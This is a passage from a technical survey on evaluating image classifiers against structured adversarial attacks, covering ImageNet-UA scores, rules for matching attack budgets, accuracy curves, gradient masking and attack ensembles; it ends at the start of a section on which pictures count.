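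### ImageNet-UA: nineteen attacks without a pixel norm

RobustBench's rankings do not include structured attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues built ImageNet-UA (for "unforeseen adversaries") to test networks against attacks they were not trained on. The attacker has full access to the network, and the defender may not train on any of the test attacks. The 2023 version described here replaced an earlier score, UAR, which compared a network with others trained against each attack.

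Every attack in the collection is a function A that takes a picture x and a set of adjustable numbers δ, and produces an altered picture. The attacker solves

maximise L(f(A(x, δ)), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where f is the network, y the correct label and L the loss. This is ordinary PGD except that the limit applies to the settings of the transformation and not to the change in the pixels. The eight core attacks are:

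| Attack | What the attacker adjusts |
|---|---|
| JPEG | The frequency coefficients in which JPEG compression stores a picture |
| Elastic | A smoothed flow field that moves pixels, adapted from StAdv |
| Wood | The shape of concentric rings, like wood grain, laid over the picture |
| Glitch | Sideways shifts of the colour channels within horizontal bars |
| Kaleidoscope | The colours and borders of polygons laid over the picture |
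| Pixel | How strongly each block of the picture blurs into one colour |
| Snow | The brightness of individual snowflakes |
| Gabor | The positions and strengths of small striped patches of noise |

The other eleven are for tuning defences or for more thorough tests. Six transform the picture itself: Blur, Edge (which changes only pixels on the edges of objects), HSV (which changes colours), Klotski (which slides blocks around), Texture (which fades everything except outlines) and Whirlpool. The remaining five cover or blend the picture with fog, layered noise, coloured dots, grey bars or a picture from another class. All nineteen except Elastic were new.

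Only about half of these attacks are strictly structured, because added snowflakes or polygons, for example, do not follow the shapes already in the picture. In a test of the core attacks, human raters correctly classified 91.2% of the altered pictures and 95.4% of the originals.

The summary score, UA2 (unforeseen adversarial accuracy), is the average accuracy over the core attacks:

UA2 = (1/8) · sum over the eight attacks of Acc(A, ε_A, f).

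Each attack has a low, a medium and a high limit ε_A, and the standard score uses the medium one. Repeating the evaluation with different random starting points changed the score by only about 0.1 points.

### Scores for norm-trained and other networks

The table gives Kaufmann and colleagues' results on ImageNet, in percent. ConvNeXt-V2-large and DINOv2 had no adversarial training, but both are large networks pretrained without labels on large image collections.

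| Attack | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, L-infinity 8/255 | ResNet-50, L2 5 | ViT-base, L-infinity 4/255 | ConvNeXt-V2-large | DINOv2 ViT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 76.8 | 87.3 | 86.1 |
| PGD, L-infinity 4/255 | 0.0 | 38.9 | 34.1 | 57.1 | 0.0 | 15.3 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 | 52.6 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 26.3 | 39.1 | 42.6 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 | 47.2 | 34.4 | 39.7 |
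| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 21.4 | 17.7 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 16.1 | 46.2 |
| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 15.5 | 17.2 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 27.1 | 4.0 | 14.2 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 19.5 | 23.1 | 29.9 |
| **UA2** | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 25.8 | 19.2 | 27.7 |

For a ResNet-50, L-infinity training improved accuracy under all eight attacks, but the gains against Kaleidoscope and Gabor were tiny. So the robustness gained from adversarial training carries over to perturbations outside the L-infinity ball, but far from fully. The best norm-trained network in the table has 57.1% accuracy under PGD and averages 25.8% under the core attacks.

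An average also does not show how much accuracy varies between attacks. The ViT-base network's accuracy ranges from 8.1% to 52.6% across the eight attacks, so it classifies at most 8.1% of pictures correctly under all eight.

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline because its UA2 is higher (13.9% against 10.0% for L-infinity training). For these two networks, the entire advantage comes from the JPEG attack, without which L2 averages 10.2% and L-infinity 10.4%. On CIFAR-10, L2 training scored higher in one comparison (45.8% against 41.5%), but the two were almost equal when the networks were trained on 50 million synthetic images (51.2% against 51.5%).

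Large modern networks without adversarial training were more robust to Elastic than the norm-trained ones, although PGD reduced ConvNeXt-V2-large's accuracy to 0.0%. Size and pretraining probably explain much of their robustness to Elastic. Among ConvNeXt-V2 networks, UA2 rose from 9.8% with 28.6 million parameters to 19.1% with 198 million.

However, DINOv2's first place is doubtful. Its accuracy under PGD fell only from 16.7% at a budget of 2/255 to 14.4% at 8/255, which suggests that PGD was missing errors. Two stronger attacks from AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.0% at every budget. For the ResNet-50 with L-infinity training, the same two attacks lowered accuracy at 4/255 only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The core attacks also search with PGD, so DINOv2's UA2 of 27.7% may be too high.

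In one comparison on this benchmark, following the gradient was a much stronger attack than trying 1,000 random settings per picture, lowering UA2 to 7.2% rather than 74.1%. Engstrom and colleagues found the reverse for rotations and shifts, which together have only three parameters.

Adversarial training even appears harmful when the settings are random rather than found by search. The ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 55.2% accuracy and the L-infinity-trained one 40.6%. The RobustBench documentation on Ecosyste.ms reports a similar result for heavy fog on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network had 74.4% accuracy and three L-infinity-trained networks had between 22.0% and 38.8%. A test with random distortions therefore cannot replace one in which an attacker chooses them.

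Attacks with random settings are a useful control in transfer tests because they show how much accuracy a model loses from image degradation alone. A small Swin transformer with L-infinity training had 71.1% accuracy on clean images, 58.2% under core attacks with random settings, and 50.4% under attacks optimized against an ordinary ResNet-50. Image degradation therefore accounted for 12.9 points of the 20.7-point loss, and optimization against the ResNet-50 accounted for the other 7.8.

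Methods designed for broader robustness scored higher than norm-based training, but by less than the paper's text suggests. On ImageNet-100, perceptual adversarial training reached a UA2 of 26.2%, or 29.5% with an added penalty on variation in the network's features. The text compares the 26.2% with a best norm-trained score of 22.6%, but the full results include an L2-trained network at 25.0%. On CIFAR-10, a method that learns which noise to train on reached 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for L-infinity training, but plain L-infinity training on 50 million synthetic images reached 51.5%.

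All these scores are for networks from 2023 or earlier, so they do not show how the current RobustBench leaders would do. Kaufmann and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks that were more robust to norm-bounded attacks tended to have a higher UA2, which gives some reason to expect better scores from newer networks. OODRobustBench examines such relationships in a larger set of 706 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, and includes attacks that differ from those used in training.

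## Setting comparable strengths for different attacks

Almost any attack succeeds if its budget is large enough, so comparing two attacks means little unless their budgets are comparable. The budget, epsilon, can't be compared directly across attacks because its units differ. It limits changes to pixel values in PGD, displacements in StAdv, movements in colour space in ReColorAdv and distances between activations in the perceptual attacks. When Laidlaw and colleagues showed people altered photographs, viewers noticed 42% of ReColorAdv's changes at a budget of 0.06, but 6% of the changes made by an attack on JPEG frequency coefficients at a budget of 0.0625.

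An evaluator can match attacks by the volume of the sets they search, by how visible their changes are, or by how hard they are for a network trained against them. These three rules give similar results for L2 and L-infinity attacks on ImageNet photographs, but they can give very different results for structured attacks. Instead of matching attacks, the evaluator can measure accuracy over a range of budgets.

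### Equal volume

Kouni and colleagues set the budget of their Gabor attack so that its ellipsoid had the same volume as the L-infinity ball of the competing attacks. In *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020), Araujo, Meunier and colleagues had used the same rule to compare L2 and L-infinity attacks.

For a picture with n values, the L-infinity ball of radius ε is a cube with sides of length 2ε, so its volume is (2ε)ⁿ. An L2 ball of radius r has the volume πⁿᐟ² rⁿ / Γ(n/2 + 1), where the gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions. Setting the two volumes equal and solving for r gives

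r = (2ε/√π) · Γ(n/2 + 1)^(1/n).

Stirling's formula, a standard approximation for large factorials, replaces the last factor by √(n/2e), where e is about 2.718. The radius is then

r ≈ ε √(2n/πe) ≈ 0.484 ε√n.

An ImageNet image has n = 150,528 values, so a budget of 4/255 corresponds to an L2 radius of about 2.95. A CIFAR image has n = 3,072, so a budget of 8/255 corresponds to a radius of about 0.84. The CIFAR radius is well above the customary L2 budget of 0.5, although Araujo and colleagues consider 0.8 roughly the largest value that avoids visible changes on CIFAR-10.

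For an ellipsoid, the formula has one more factor:

ε_Gabor ≈ ε √(2n/πe) · det(M)^(1/2n).

The determinant of M is the product of the penalties along all the axes, so the rule fixes only the product of the axis lengths. For example, an ellipse ten times as long as a circle and a tenth as wide has the same area. For a whole colour channel, n is the number of pixels, and M covers both the rows and columns.

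Matching attacks by volume requires no trained network or human participants, and two evaluators who apply it will get the same number. But many structured attacks have no volume to match. A StAdv flow field for a CIFAR picture has 2,048 numbers and the picture has 3,072, so the warped versions form a surface with zero volume, like a sheet of paper in a room. Rotations and perturbations that a mask confines to low frequencies also have zero volume. An LPIPS ball has a volume, but there is no practical formula for it.

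Two sets of equal volume can also have almost nothing in common. In a random point of the L-infinity ball, each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between −ε and ε, which gives an L2 norm of about 0.577 ε√n. This is more than the 0.484 ε√n of the matching L2 ball, and with thousands of values there is very little variation around it. Araujo and colleagues proved that the shared fraction of the two balls shrinks to zero as n grows. For CIFAR-10, their formula limits it to about one part in ten trillion. (The table in the paper lists far smaller fractions, which do not follow from the formula.)

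The overlap also doesn't show where attacks will find adversarial examples. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) compared L1 and L-infinity attacks on networks without special defences. Most of the L1 ball lay inside the L-infinity ball, but none of the L1 adversarial examples did. An attack searches for the worst points in a set, and these may lie in a part that makes up almost none of the set's volume.

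### A plain L2 attack as a control

The equal-volume L2 ball allows single values to change by far more than the limit used in training. On ImageNet, a radius of 2.95 lets an attacker change eight colour values by the full 255 levels, while training at 4/255 covers changes of up to four levels. The attacker could instead change about 2,200 values, or 1.5% of the picture, by 16 levels each. On CIFAR, a radius of 0.84 allows one value to change by about 215 levels, while training covers changes of up to eight.

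L2 attacks use their freedom to change some values more than others. Araujo and colleagues ran L2 PGD with the equal-volume budget on CIFAR-10 and recorded the largest change to any value in each picture. It averaged 0.075 (19 levels) on an undefended network and 0.200 (51 levels) on a network trained against L-infinity changes of 0.031. The L2 size of the change was 0.83 in both cases, but training against small changes had led the attack to concentrate it on fewer values. The trained network kept 37% accuracy under this attack and 43% under L-infinity PGD.

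Kouni and colleagues compared the Gabor attack with two attacks that had to stay inside an L-infinity ball. The Gabor attack's changes follow particular frequencies and can also leave the ball that adversarial training covers. Either difference could explain its higher transfer rate.

A plain L2 attack of equal volume would help separate the two explanations, since it can also leave the ball but does not favour any frequency. It is easy to add, because replacing M with the identity matrix turns the Gabor attack into ordinary L2 PGD with the same number of steps and the same loss. The radius is 2.95 for a whole ImageNet picture, or 1.70 for each colour channel if the attack treats channels separately. If this control transferred between defended networks as well as the Gabor attack does, the frequency structure would have added nothing. Leaving the ball would not be enough to explain the result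 if the control did no better than the L-infinity attacks.

An attack that leaves the L-infinity ball can defeat an L-infinity-trained network almost completely, even without any image structure. Laidlaw and colleagues' L-infinity-trained ImageNet-100 network had 55.7% accuracy under L-infinity changes of 4/255 and 3.7% under L2 changes of 4.7. This L2 budget is 1.6 times the equal-volume one, and the attacks had direct access to the network, so the figures don't predict how well a transfer attack would do.

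The control also has a weakness, because the Gabor ellipsoid is so long in some directions that its perturbations could have an L2 norm much larger than 2.95. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) dealt with a similar problem by recording the L1 size of each successful perturbation and giving that size to a second attack as its budget for the same picture. An evaluator could do this with the L2 size of each Gabor perturbation and see whether plain L2 PGD succeeds as often.

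The main experiment by Shirian and colleagues suggests a further control, which is to cap the change to any single value while holding the L1 budget fixed. Against ordinary networks, the attacks hardly needed large changes. A cap of 32/255 or lower preserved at least 95% of the original success rate in all 18 combinations of attack and network. But on both L-infinity-trained networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, the L1 version of Auto-PGD lost more than 5% of its successes even under the loosest cap, 64/255. One would expect this if training had left mainly large changes for the attacker to use. A second L1 attack, SLIDE, gave less support to this idea, since it kept its success rate on the ImageNet network at a cap of 4/255. However, SLIDE's capped and uncapped versions used different projection methods, which makes the comparison less reliable.

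Most robust ImageNet networks are trained to resist any perturbation of up to 4/255, so a structured attack with the same cap would succeed only where that training had failed. The attack has to apply the cap at every step. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD succeeded 92% of the time with a cap of 16/255 at every step, but 47% of the time when Shirian and colleagues ran it uncapped and clipped the result afterwards.

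### Equal visibility

Another option is to choose budgets at which people notice each attack's changes equally often. Laidlaw and colleagues collected the data for this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They tested seven attacks, each at small, medium and large budgets, on photographs from ImageNet-100.

Each participant saw an original picture and its altered version in random order, each for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second between them. The participant then said whether the two were the same or different. Laidlaw and colleagues gathered about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, or five per pair, with about 130 pairs for each attack and budget. They also included pairs of identical pictures, and participants called 4.1% of these different.

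The table gives the share of altered pairs that participants called different, with the budget in brackets. L-infinity and L2 budgets are on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and the others are in each attack's own units.

| Attack | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 7% (2/255) | 11% (4/255) | 39% (8/255) |
| L2 | 8% (2.35) | 12% (4.71) | 51% (9.41) |
| JPEG | 6% (0.0625) | 16% (0.125) | 51% (0.25) |
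| StAdv | 8% (0.025) | 17% (0.05) | 37% (0.1) |
| ReColorAdv | 14% (0.03) | 42% (0.06) | 75% (0.12) |
| PPGD | 7% (0.25) | 9% (0.5) | 25% (1) |
| LPA | 14% (0.25) | 27% (0.5) | 45% (1) |

Laidlaw and colleagues describe attack budgets with the same label, such as "small" or "medium", as similarly visible. This is roughly true of the small budgets, where the rates at which people saw a difference are mostly not far above the 4.1% for identical pictures. For the medium budgets, which they used to compare defences on ImageNet-100, the rates range from 9% to 42%. ReColorAdv at 0.03 or slightly less would be a fairer match for L-infinity changes of 4/255.

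The correction makes recolouring look weaker. At the medium budget, recolouring left the L-infinity-trained network with 37.5% accuracy, and people noticed the change in 42% of the pairs. StAdv left it with 4.6% accuracy, and people noticed the change in 17% of the pairs. The plain L2 attack left it with 3.7% accuracy, and people noticed the change in 12%. At these budgets, neither structured attack reduced accuracy more than the L2 attack, although both were more visible.

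On ImageNet, the equal-volume rule gives L∞ and L2 attacks fairly similar visibility. It pairs an L∞ budget of 4/255, at which people noticed the changes 11% of the time, with an L2 budget of 2.95, which lies between two L2 budgets at which they noticed the changes 8% and 12% of the time. More visible changes would therefore not explain the success of an equal-volume L2 attack.

Crowd studies take time and money, so evaluators would like to use a computed distance instead. Laidlaw and colleagues measured how well several distances, including LPIPS, SSIM and L2, correlated with how often people noticed each attack. LPIPS computed with AlexNet did best, with a correlation of 0.94. LPIPS with a trained ResNet-50 was slightly worse, and even LPIPS with a randomly weighted network correlated better than L2.

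An LPIPS budget does not reliably limit how visible an attack's changes are, despite the correlation of 0.94 between averages. PPGD and LPA both had an LPIPS budget of 0.5, but people noticed 9% of PPGD's changes and 27% of LPA's.

The ratings also depend on which network the attacker targeted. OpenAI (2019) observed in a blog post about the research behind ImageNet-UA that an attack with a large budget uses all of it only against a strong defence, so pictures that fool an ordinary network can look almost untouched at the same epsilon. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided this problem by targeting networks trained against the same attack. A study of newer defended networks would need new pictures, because attacks may have to make more visible changes to fool stronger defences.

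A more basic objection is that visibility is the wrong quantity to match for some structured attacks. A recoloured car may look different from the original and still be obviously a car, yet matching by visibility heavily restricts such an attack. Matching by visibility suits attacks that are supposed to go unnoticed, but for attacks that only have to leave the object recognisable, it would be better to match how often people still name it correctly.

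### Equal difficulty for a trained network

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in an earlier version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, matched attacks by how well a network can learn to resist them. To score a network M against an attack A, they measured its accuracy at six budgets and compared it with the accuracy of networks trained on A itself:

UAR(A) = 100 × [ sum over k of Acc(A, εₖ, M) ] / [ sum over k of ATA(A, εₖ) ], for k = 1, …, 6.

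UAR stands for unforeseen adversarial robustness. ATA, the adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy under attack A at budget εₖ among networks trained against A at any budget. The reference networks for ImageNet-100 were all ResNet-50s. A UAR score near 100 means the network does about as well as if its developers had known the attack in advance.

For Elastic, the smoothed version of StAdv, the six ATA values are 85.9%, 83.2%, 78.1%, 75.6%, 57.0% and 22.5%, which add up to 402.3%. Suppose a network's accuracies at the same budgets are 80%, 70%, 40%, 20%, 5% and 1%, which add up to 216%. Its UAR is 100 × 216/402.3, or about 54. The score depends heavily on the choice of budgets, since it would be about 89 with only the two smallest and 7.5 with only the two largest.

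Kang and colleagues chose the budgets for each attack by a fixed procedure:

1. **Lower end.** Find the largest budget at which an adversarially trained network does almost as well under attack as an ordinary network does on clean pictures. For ImageNet-100 this meant within 3 points of 87%.
2. **Upper end.** Find the smallest budget that either pushes the accuracy of an adversarially trained network below 25% or produces pictures that confuse people.
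3. **Candidates.** Starting from the lower end, keep doubling the budget up to the upper end. Train networks at these budgets and compute the ATA at each.
4. **Selection.** Keep the six budgets whose ATA values are closest to those of the L-infinity attack at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 levels.

For the Gabor noise attack, the candidate budgets ranged from 6.25 to 3,200, and the procedure selected 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600. The table shows how closely the attacks matched at the third and sixth budgets. The L1 and L2 budgets are for pixel values from 0 to 1.

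| Attack | Third budget | ATA | Sixth budget | ATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 4/255 | 76.2% | 32/255 | 12.9% |
| L2 | 2.35 | 79.6% | 18.8 | 19.9% |
| L1 | 300 | 76.3% | 2,400 | 36.1% |
| Elastic | 2 | 78.1% | 16 | 22.5% |
| JPEG | 0.25 | 79.3% | 2 | 1.1% |
| Fog | 512 | 79.0% | 8,192 | 64.7% |
| Snow | 0.25 | 77.7% | 8 | 41.2% |
| Gabor noise | 25 | 79.8% | 1,600 | 14.6% |

All eight attacks are about equally difficult at the third budget, but at the sixth, the accuracies range from 1.1% to 64.7%. Fog presumably made the pictures too confusing for people before it became hard enough for trained networks. Dividing by the ATA corrects for part of this mismatch, but an evaluator who wants a single matched budget should choose one from the middle of the budget range.

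To measure how well norm-based training carries over to other attacks, Kang and colleagues averaged UAR over L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor noise. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 14.0, the best L-infinity-trained network 42.3 and the best L2-trained network 50.7. The L2-trained network therefore reached about half the accuracy that training on each attack would have given. Raising the L-infinity training budget from 4/255 to 32/255 increased the score against L-infinity attacks from 72.1 to 88.1, but lowered the average for the other six from 42.3 to 31.8. A test with L-infinity attacks alone would therefore have favoured the network that was weaker, on average, against the other six.

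UAR can compare attacks whose strengths can't be matched by volume or a common unit. An attack that is hard for every network does not lower the score unfairly, because it also lowers the reference accuracy. Calibration takes the most computation, and Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks for it. Scoring another defence then takes only six tests per attack, but a new attack, such as the Gabor frame attack, requires its own set of trained networks before anyone can compute a score.

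Scores also depend on how well the reference network was trained. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues' StAdv-trained network had 53.9% accuracy under StAdv, while a perceptually trained network that was not trained on the attack reached 64.5%. If the first network were the reference at that single budget, the second would score 120. Architecture causes a similar problem, since a larger network may score well because the reference networks are ResNet-50s.

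Attacks that are equally hard to resist can also differ in how visible they are. The table pairs L-infinity changes of 4/255 with a JPEG budget of 0.25, and Laidlaw and colleagues' results support this pairing. The two attacks succeeded on 44.3% and 44.0% of pictures against networks trained to resist them. But people noticed 11% of the L-infinity changes and 51% of the JPEG changes. To match the attacks by visibility instead, an evaluator would use a JPEG budget between 0.0625 and 0.125.

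For L2, the rules roughly agree. Both difficulty and visibility place the equivalent of 4/255 between 2.35 and 4.71, and equal volume gives 2.95.

### Accuracy curves

When the rules for choosing budgets disagree, a result at any single budget depends on which rule was used. The evaluator can instead run each attack at many budgets and plot accuracy against budget. Kang and colleagues did this for an ImageNet-100 network trained against large L2 changes. The network seemed to resist the Elastic attack well at small budgets, but its accuracy collapsed at larger ones, and its robustness to L2 did not carry over. OpenAI warns in its post that testing over too narrow a range of budgets can reverse conclusions about robustness.

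Doubling the budget from one test to the next covers a wide range in few runs. The curve of accuracy against budget should begin where the attack has almost no effect and continue until accuracy is close to zero or people can no longer recognise the images. Algorithms that look for the smallest successful perturbation can produce the whole curve from one search per image.

Two networks' curves for the same attack are easy to compare. If one network is more accurate at every budget, the ranking does not depend on the budget. If the curves cross, neither network is better overall, and the evaluator should report where they cross.

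Comparing two attacks on one network is harder because their budgets have different units. The comparison needs a measure that applies to both, such as visibility, the share of people who notice the change. Laidlaw and colleagues' study gives each attack's success rate at three visibilities, measured on a network trained against that attack. L2 succeeded 40.6%, 59.0% and 88.5% of the time at visibilities of 8%, 12% and 51%. ReColorAdv succeeded 14.8%, 30.8% and 71.1% of the time at visibilities of 14%, 42% and 75%. L2 therefore succeeded much more often at any visibility that both attacks cover. StAdv and L-infinity had almost equal success rates at their highest visibilities, with 55.4% at a visibility of 37% for StAdv and 55.7% at 39% for L-infinity.

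However, each of these attacks was tested on a different network. To find out whether L-infinity training leaves a particular weakness to structured changes, an evaluator would have to plot results for all the attacks on the same L-infinity-trained network.

Curves can also expose a failed search. When a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, the true worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the budget. Yet Shirian and colleagues found that Auto-PGD, run on an ordinary ImageNet transformer, succeeded on 78.75% of pictures with a cap of 32/255 and on only 63.5% without a cap. The uncapped search therefore missed an allowed perturbation on at least 15% of the pictures. More searching may help. On a ResNet-50 with a smaller discrepancy, five runs instead of one reduced the gap from 4 points to 2. A simple fix is to count a picture as misclassified at a given budget if the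 attack succeeded at that budget or any smaller one.

Measuring a curve takes several times as many attack runs as testing a single budget, and it lets readers pick the point that suits them. The evaluator can limit this by fixing the range and the summary score before running anything, and by marking the equal-volume, equal-visibility and equal-difficulty budgets on each curve where they exist. If a structured attack beats the plain L2 attack at all the marked points, the result does not depend on which rule is chosen. If it wins only at equal volume, its advantage may come from making changes that people notice more easily.

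## Running the attacks and counting their successes

An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the search missed an adversarial picture. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a better search can only lower it. The success rate also depends on which pictures are included in the total, so the same run can give 22% or 38%.

### Making the search strong enough

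An attack needs enough steps to finish its search. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, suggest doubling the number of steps. If the success rate rises, the first run was too short. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a budget of 8/255, they found that white-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though an attack on one defence took a million. Smaller steps and larger budgets both require longer runs. With a budget of 8 levels and a step of a quarter of a level, PGD needs 32 steps just to get from the original image to the edge of the allowed set.

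Extra steps do not make up for a badly chosen step size. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes, and each time the loss levelled off below the value that Auto-PGD reached. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the budget. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress at steps 22, 41, 57 and so on, and halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. An evaluator should likewise try several step sizes for a structured attack, using the attack's own units, such as displacement for StAdv or colour shift for ReColorAdv.

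Restarts help because the loss has many separate peaks. Carlini and colleagues report that ten random starting points work well, and a picture counts as misclassified if any of the runs succeeds. Shirian and colleagues increased Auto-PGD's success rate on an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 from 88.7% to 92.4% by running it five times instead of once.

The choice of loss can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Croce and Hein compared several versions of PGD on 43 networks trained against L-infinity changes. With the cross-entropy loss, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best fixed-step version and 54.0% under Auto-PGD. Switching Auto-PGD to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.5%. Attacks aimed at particular wrong labels are also worth running, because raising the score of one rival class is a different search from lowering the score of the correct class.

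An evaluator should check that a new attack can succeed before treating its failures as evidence that a classifier is robust. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying the attack on defences that other researchers have already broken and on networks built to be weak.

### Misleading gradients

Gradient masking makes the gradients useless without removing the weakness, and it can have several causes. For example, suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel then almost never alters the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot use it to choose a perturbation. But a change of a few levels can still push many pixels across a rounding threshold and change the label.

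An attack can also fail for purely numerical reasons, as when the classifier is so confident that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein restored the gradient in one CIFAR-10 defence by dividing its output scores by a constant, and the defence's measured robustness fell sharply.

Carlini and colleagues list several results that should make an evaluator suspicious:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
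- An attack that uses no gradients, or one built on another network, succeeds on pictures where the white-box attack fails.
- Random sampling within the allowed set finds adversarial pictures that the gradient search missed.
- The success rate does not rise with the budget, or stays below 100% when there is no limit at all.

The last symptom is less reliable for structured attacks. An unlimited pixel attack should always succeed eventually, because it can replace the whole picture. An attacker who can only rotate the picture cannot do this, so a success rate below 100% may be correct.

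When a structured attack fails, the cause may also be the transformation rather than the network. Engstrom and colleagues found, for example, that following the gradient works poorly for rotations. Random sampling takes little compute when an attack has only a few settings, so there is little reason to leave it out. It is a much weaker check for StAdv, whose flow field has thousands of settings.

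If a defence masks its gradients, the evaluator has to adapt the attack, for example with a smooth substitute like the one used against MeanSparse. For a defence that removes noise from the image before classifying it, the substitute can return its input unchanged, because the real filter's output is close to its input. For a defence that adds random noise, the attack can average the gradient over several random draws. Carlini and colleagues also advise fixing the noise to a single value first. If the attack fails with the noise fixed, it is probably not working properly.

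Gradient masking can hide a network's weakness by making an attack fail, so checks for masking matter most when a network appears to resist the attack. If a structured attack succeeds against a defended network with images inside the stated limits, the failure is real even if the gradients are masked.

### Adversarial examples that standard attacks miss

Two studies have measured how much individual attacks miss. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine networks, seven of them with some form of adversarial training or another defence. They limited each attack to a combined total of 2,000 forward passes (computing the output) and backward passes (computing the gradient) through the network per picture.

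For each picture, Cinà and colleagues recorded the smallest successful perturbation that any attack had found. These minimum sizes give a reference curve of accuracy against budget. An attack's optimality score compares its own curve with the reference:

score = (B − area under the attack's curve) / (B − area under the reference curve).

B is the clean accuracy multiplied by the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero. If the clean accuracy is 80% and the reference curve reaches zero at a budget of 10 levels, B is 8. If the reference has an area of 3, an attack with an area of 3.5 scores (8 − 3.5)/(8 − 3), or 90%.

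No attack scored 100%, so each one missed smaller perturbations that others found. On CIFAR-10, the best L2 attacks scored 92.9% and the best L-infinity attack scored 97.6%. Different implementations of the same attack also gave very different results. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART used five restarts by default and ran out of passes before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet, the original L-infinity version scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the first used the cross-entropy loss and the second used the DLR loss. They also found programming errors that crashed some attacks. Many implementations return the last image of the search, even if an earlier one was better.

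In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues combined such attacks into ensembles. They used minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so one run per picture gives the whole accuracy curve. A greedy procedure builds the ensemble by repeatedly giving more passes to whichever attack improves the score most per added pass. The earlier *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) builds its ensembles for one fixed budget. Scionis and colleagues chose their ensembles on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 pictures for each network and norm.

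The table compares the largest ensemble, with 12,000 passes per picture, with AutoAttack at the standard budgets on the 13 test networks.

| Norm | Networks on which the ensemble did at least as well | Average difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower with the ensemble |
| L2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower with the ensemble |
| L-infinity | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points lower with AutoAttack |

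The largest gap was on an ImageNet network under L2, where accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at least 4.8% of the images. The ensemble's extra passes do not fully explain its advantage under L2, because a smaller ensemble with 4,000 passes did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 networks, and AutoAttack used more than 6,000 on several of them.

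On the four L2-trained networks, AutoAttack and the largest ensemble gave L2 accuracies within 0.1 points of each other. On 21 of the 22 L-infinity-trained networks, AutoAttack left L2 accuracy 0.1 to 4.8 points higher than the ensemble did, and on the remaining one both reduced it to zero. AutoAttack under L2 was thus least reliable on networks trained against a different kind of perturbation. Structured attacks are also usually run on networks trained against a different kind of perturbation, and far fewer people have tuned these attacks.

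Scionis and colleagues' ensembles contain only white-box attacks that follow gradients, so they do not reliably test defences with masked gradients. AutoAttack at least includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Scionis and colleagues suggest that semantic attacks could be added to the ensembles, which would require a common way of measuring how much computation the attacks use.

### Equal effort

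Kouni and colleagues gave their Gabor attack and Fourier PGD 20 steps each, "to enable a fair comparison", and left AutoAttack at its own settings. With those settings, AutoAttack runs up to 1,900 gradient steps and another 5,000 queries on a picture that survives every attack. It drops a picture as soon as one attack succeeds, so the amount of computation depends on the network. Twenty steps of PGD take 40 passes. In Scionis and colleagues' tests, AutoAttack averaged fewer than 200 passes per picture on networks with no L-infinity robustness, about as many as one 100-step run takes, and almost 6,700 on some of the most robust networks.

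Steps are a poor unit of effort because the work per step varies between attacks. The Lagrangian perceptual attack uses about 1,000 passes through the network per picture, so comparing it with 20-step PGD is little help in judging the value of a perceptual limit. Passes are a better unit, but they leave out work done outside the network, such as the Gabor attack's matrix inverse and its search for λ, so an evaluator should also report running time.

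To compare the efficiency of two attacks, an evaluator should give both the same number of passes. To test whether a network withstands a set of changes, it is better to run each attack until more steps no longer help. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. With PGD, 100 steps may be too few. On Reznik and colleagues' four robust ImageNet networks, 100-step PGD left accuracy 1.6 to 4.3 points higher than AutoAttack did.

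AutoAttack's extra computation makes the Gabor attack's higher transfer rate more impressive only if that computation helps with transfer. It may not, because AutoAttack uses it to change the source network's decision, and an image that barely changes that decision may not fool another network. Running ordinary PGD for 20 steps, and then all the attacks for 40 and 100 steps, would show how much the number of steps affects the transfer rate.

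### Which pictures count

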